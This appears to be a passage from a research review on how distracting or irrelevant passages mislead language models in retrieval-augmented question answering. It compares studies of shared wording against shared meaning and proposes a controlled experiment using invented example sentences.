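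Jia and Liang examined four of the systems more closely. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, these systems took their answer from that sentence in 96.6% of cases. They were mostly choosing the false answer itself, whereas in NoLiMa the sentence with the question's keyword might have done harm just by drawing attention away from the needle.

The added sentences resemble the questions in meaning as well as wording, since both concern a broadcaster's television distribution. Another of Jia and Liang's attacks comes closer to testing wording alone. It adds ten words with no grammar or sense, which a search procedure picks to lower a system's F1 score as much as possible. The four systems' average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7 when the search could use the question's words, and to 46.1 when it could use only common English words. Repeating the question's words therefore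 caused much of the drop, even without a meaningful sentence around them. But the search tailored each string to one system, and other systems given the same strings mostly scored between 45 and 61.

The grammatical sentences misled the systems less often when the original paragraph also repeated wording from the question. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. This fits the toy calculation, in which the café sentence loses most of its advantage once the answer passage uses the question's wording.

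None of these systems was a transformer, so induction heads cannot explain their errors. Later models may also depend less on shared words, since *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that this dependence declines as models get larger and train longer. The paper compares a model's accuracy when shared words point to the right answer and when they point to the wrong one.

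Training on misleading sentences can give a false impression of progress. When Jia and Liang retrained one system on such sentences, its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then changed the false answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, its F1 fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers used in training.

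### A score for distraction

*The Distracting Effect* measures how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model to answer. The researchers gave a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

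A score near 0 means the model almost certainly declines to answer, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers. In practice, the researchers used the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model did not have to generate any text.

The questions came from four datasets: Natural Questions (1,926 questions), PopQA (950), TriviaQA (987) and WebQuestions (837). The seven models were Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 3 (3 and 7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion).

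A passage can score high even if the model did not copy from it, because the model might ignore the instruction and answer from its training. The researchers argue that this would affect all passages for the same question roughly equally, so they compare scores only among those passages. The smallest Falcon model often failed to abstain whatever the passage contained. Even so, the models largely agreed on which passages were most distracting.

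Some of the passages came from a search of Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others, in four types. The examples below are invented versions for the Halden bridge:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | "Karin Vold drew up the plans for the bridge at Moss." |
| Hypothetical | "Under the rejected 1920 scheme, Anton Moe would have designed the Halden bridge." |
| Negation | "It is a myth that Anton Moe designed the Halden bridge." |
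| Modal | "Anton Moe may have designed the Halden bridge." |

The researchers excluded any passage that contained the right answer or that another model classified as implying it. Of the four types of written passages, modal passages were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages were the least.

The related-topic example resembles the paraphrased distractor about Moss. It names a designer for a different bridge, while the other three types connect a wrong name to the Halden bridge itself. A distractor may therefore do more harm when it concerns the exact subject of the question than when it concerns a similar one. But the four types also differ in wording, which the researchers did not match.

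One of their examples shows the same contrast. The question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One distracting passage mentions a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, even though the prompt also contained the right passage. It answered correctly when the distractor was about other Willie Nelson songs in other films. The first distractor repeats the song's title, so a head could have found it by matching either the title's words or the song they refer to. The model's answer also left out the warning that the belief was mistaken, as might happen if a head carried forward only the film's name.

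### Reranking and the answer passage

Many search systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and re-sorts the results. Reranking increased the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions. Passages near the top were also more distracting than those further down. The researchers suggest that an irrelevant passage that gets past both stages of the search is especially likely to mislead the language model too.

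For each question, the paper also compares the most distracting passage from each method. Ordinary search followed by reranking produced the most distracting one most often, but another method produced a more distracting passage for about 48% of the questions.

To check that the score predicts real errors, they put a distractor in the prompt together with the answer passage. They called a distractor weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. The table shows each model's accuracy on Natural Questions with the answer passage alone, and how many percentage points it lost when the prompt also contained a distractor. The losses are averages over both orders of the two passages:

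| Model | Accuracy with the answer passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

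Hard distractors lowered accuracy much more than weak ones in every model, including the largest. A passage that misleads a model when shown alone therefore also tends to mislead it when the right passage is present, although most answers stay correct.

The researchers then trained two of the Llama models on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. This helped most when no passage contained the answer. In those cases, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When the prompt did contain the answer, training on distracting passages gave 59.8%, slightly below the 62.4% from training on ordinary search results, a trade-off similar to that of HAPAX training.

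### Word-matching and dense retrieval

BM25 looks for passages that share words with the question, while a dense retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors and compares those, so it can find passages that use other words. If irrelevant passages from BM25 did more harm than those from a dense retriever, this might suggest that shared wording misleads models more than shared meaning does. The opposite result might suggest that shared meaning misleads them more.

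*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using questions from Natural Questions. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer and a varying number without it. The others came from BM25, a dense retriever (e5 or Contriever) or a random sample. Three language models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Gemini families, answered the questions.

Accuracy generally fell as the number of irrelevant passages grew, and passages from e5 lowered it more than those from BM25 or the random sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Every prompt contained the answer passage, so the differences cannot come from one retriever missing it more often.

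That matters because e5 had a recall of 0.90 in the top 40 results, while BM25 had only 0.73. The gap can be larger when a question uses unusual wording. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a word-matching search returned something for 99.6% of paraphrased questions but lost the content needed for the answer in 64.4% of cases. A comparison that used each retriever's raw results would confuse the effects of missing answers with those of distraction.

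The results seem to favour meaning as the stronger source of distraction, but e5 is also a better retriever overall, so its irrelevant passages may be closer to the question in every way. In an example from Jin and colleagues, e5 returned passages about Nigeria's climate and geography. BM25 returned passages about the Gulf Stream, wind direction and the climate of the United Kingdom, and the researchers marked three of its five passages as unrelated to the question. This example compares passages on the right subject with passages that happen to share some words with the question. The e5 passages may well share the question's most important words too, such as the name of the country.

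Dense retrieval is also not a pure measure of meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $d$ that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. A model succeeds if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

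$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

Models trained for dense retrieval and similar tasks did almost perfectly when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. A dense retriever might therefore confuse "the architect hired the engineer" with "the engineer hired the architect".

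The same problem may affect the reranking results. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) argues that shared words can mislead rerankers too. When reranking produces more distracting passages, the cause could be repeated wording, similar meaning or both.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested ordinary language models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Shared words made sentences' internal states more similar at every depth, though less so in later layers. Attention heads take these states as input, so wording could influence a head's matching even deep in the model. However, a head uses only part of the state, and some heads may pick out meaning more reliably than the whole vector does.

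### When two passages give different answers

Other studies give a model two passages that support different answers and record which answer it gives. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagree about yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They paired one page for "yes" with one for "no", in both orders, and calculated how often the model gave the answer each page supported.

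For every model except GPT-4, a page's similarity to the question in a dense retriever's vector space strongly predicted how often the page won. The longest run of words it shared with the question was a weaker predictor. This again seems to suggest that shared meaning misleads more than shared words, but the vector similarity may partly reflect shared words. The longest run is also a crude measure of wording, because it misses words from the question that appear elsewhere on the page.

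Wan and colleagues also edited the pages, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. In one edit, they added a line at the top saying what question the text was about, with the question written out. The page's argument stayed the same, but the page won substantially more often than when they added a neutral "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Edits meant to make pages more relevant, which also included stuffing them with keywords from the question, generally helped.

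The added line repeats the question's wording, but it also signals that the page is relevant. A line that stated the topic in different words would help separate these two effects. The experiment is also weak evidence about copying a name, since "yes" and "no" are the model's judgments and need not appear in the pages.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) is closer to the Halden case, because the competing answers appear in the passages. Each question, taken from Natural Questions or TriviaQA, came with one passage written by a language model and one found by a retriever, and only one of the two led to the right answer. When the retrieved passage led to the right answer, the four models tested answered correctly only 15% to 22% of the time. They mostly gave the wrong answer from the generated passage.

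The generated passages were closer to the questions in both wording and meaning. On one set of TriviaQA questions, average word overlap with the question was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. Average BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors, was 0.90 and 0.86. The two scales are not comparable, so the larger gap in word overlap does not show that wording mattered more. The models' preference for the generated passage generally grew with the gap in similarity. In the examples, the more similar passage often mirrored the question's phrasing, while the less similar one required the model to recognise a synonym or draw an inference.

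To rule out other explanations, the researchers kept the two kinds of passage within 3% of each other in average length, randomised their order, and repeated the analysis on questions where the model's own belief matched neither passage. The preference for generated passages remained, and it hardly changed when they switched the retriever from Contriever to BM25. Llama-2-7B followed the generated passage about three times as often as the retrieved one with both retrievers.

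Retrieved passages are also often fragments of a longer article, whereas generated ones are complete. Llama-2-13B's preference for generated passages on Natural Questions fell from about 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 when those passages stopped before the end of the text, although they were about as similar to the question as before. A distractor can therefore become more persuasive without becoming more similar to the question.

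### Rewording a distractor while keeping its meaning

In principle, researchers could separate the effects of wording and meaning by rewording a distractor and changing nothing else. Jia and Liang considered using paraphrases in 2017 but noted that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Language models have since made paraphrases cheap to produce. For *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote 185,254 paraphrases of questions for $10.22, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and avoid near-identical phrasing. But these paraphrases serve as distractors for embedding models, which produce vectors for search and do not write answers.

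Recent work on distractors often doesn't compare the effects of shared wording and shared meaning. *MUDDLE* (2026) compares documents on the same topic with random ones, so wording and meaning change together. *PrismRAG* (2025) creates distractors by changing the names, places and times in a passage, which changes the facts but can leave most of the wording intact.

A paraphrase can also introduce problems. It may be longer, less natural or less believable than the original, or turn a specific answer into a vague one. If a distractor is very close to the answer passage, it may answer the question. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) found that passages language models had written as irrelevant examples were often so similar to the right passage that they might count as correct. Jia and Liang found one such case among the 100 sentences they checked, where their procedure had replaced "Muslim"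 with "Islamic".

The wrong name may also become more likely just because it is in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models gave a distracting token a higher probability whenever it appeared in the context, whether that context was on a related topic, an irrelevant topic, or just a random token. Without a baseline for this effect, researchers could mistake it for an effect of wording or meaning.

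The main studies control for some of these factors but not for all of them:

| Study | What it controls or checks | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | Answer type; whether the added sentence is really wrong | Wording and meaning together, except in the nonsense strings |
| *The Distracting Effect* | Whether the distractor contains the answer; order in the two-passage test | Wording, meaning and how the passage presents its answer |
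| Jin and colleagues | The answer passage; number of distractors | How closely the distractors fit the subject |
| Wan and colleagues | Order; the page's argument, when they add the question | Repeating the question and announcing relevance |
| *Blinded by Generated Contexts* | Length, order and the model's own beliefs | Wording and meaning together |

A more complete test would vary wording and meaning independently. For the Halden question, the answer passage could stay as "The river crossing at Halden follows plans drawn up by Ingrid Solberg", while each prompt adds one of these invented distractors:

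| | Repeats "bridge was designed by" | Uses other words |
|---|---|---|
| About a bridge's designer | "In Moss, the road bridge was designed by Anton Moe." | "In Moss, the river crossing follows plans from Anton Moe." |
| About a poster | "A poster of the bridge was designed by Anton Moe." | "A poster showing the crossing is artwork from Anton Moe." |

All four sentences have ten words and end with the same name. Comparing the columns would show the effect of wording, and comparing the rows the effect of meaning. An unrelated sentence such as "Every Tuesday the choir in Bergen rehearses with Anton Moe" would show how often the model gives the name just because it appears. The experiment would need many such sets, and people would have to check that the sentences in each row mean nearly the same and sound equally natural.

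This design could also link distraction to the two kinds of induction head. A limited search found no study that measures token and concept heads while a model answers from misleading passages. Feucht and colleagues' prompts contain no passages that compete to answer a question. Suppose researchers disabled the token heads. If the model then answered "Moe" less often by the same proportion in all four cells, the heads probably help copy the name wherever the model finds it. If the proportional drop were much larger in the left-hand column, the heads more likely help the model find the passage by its wording.
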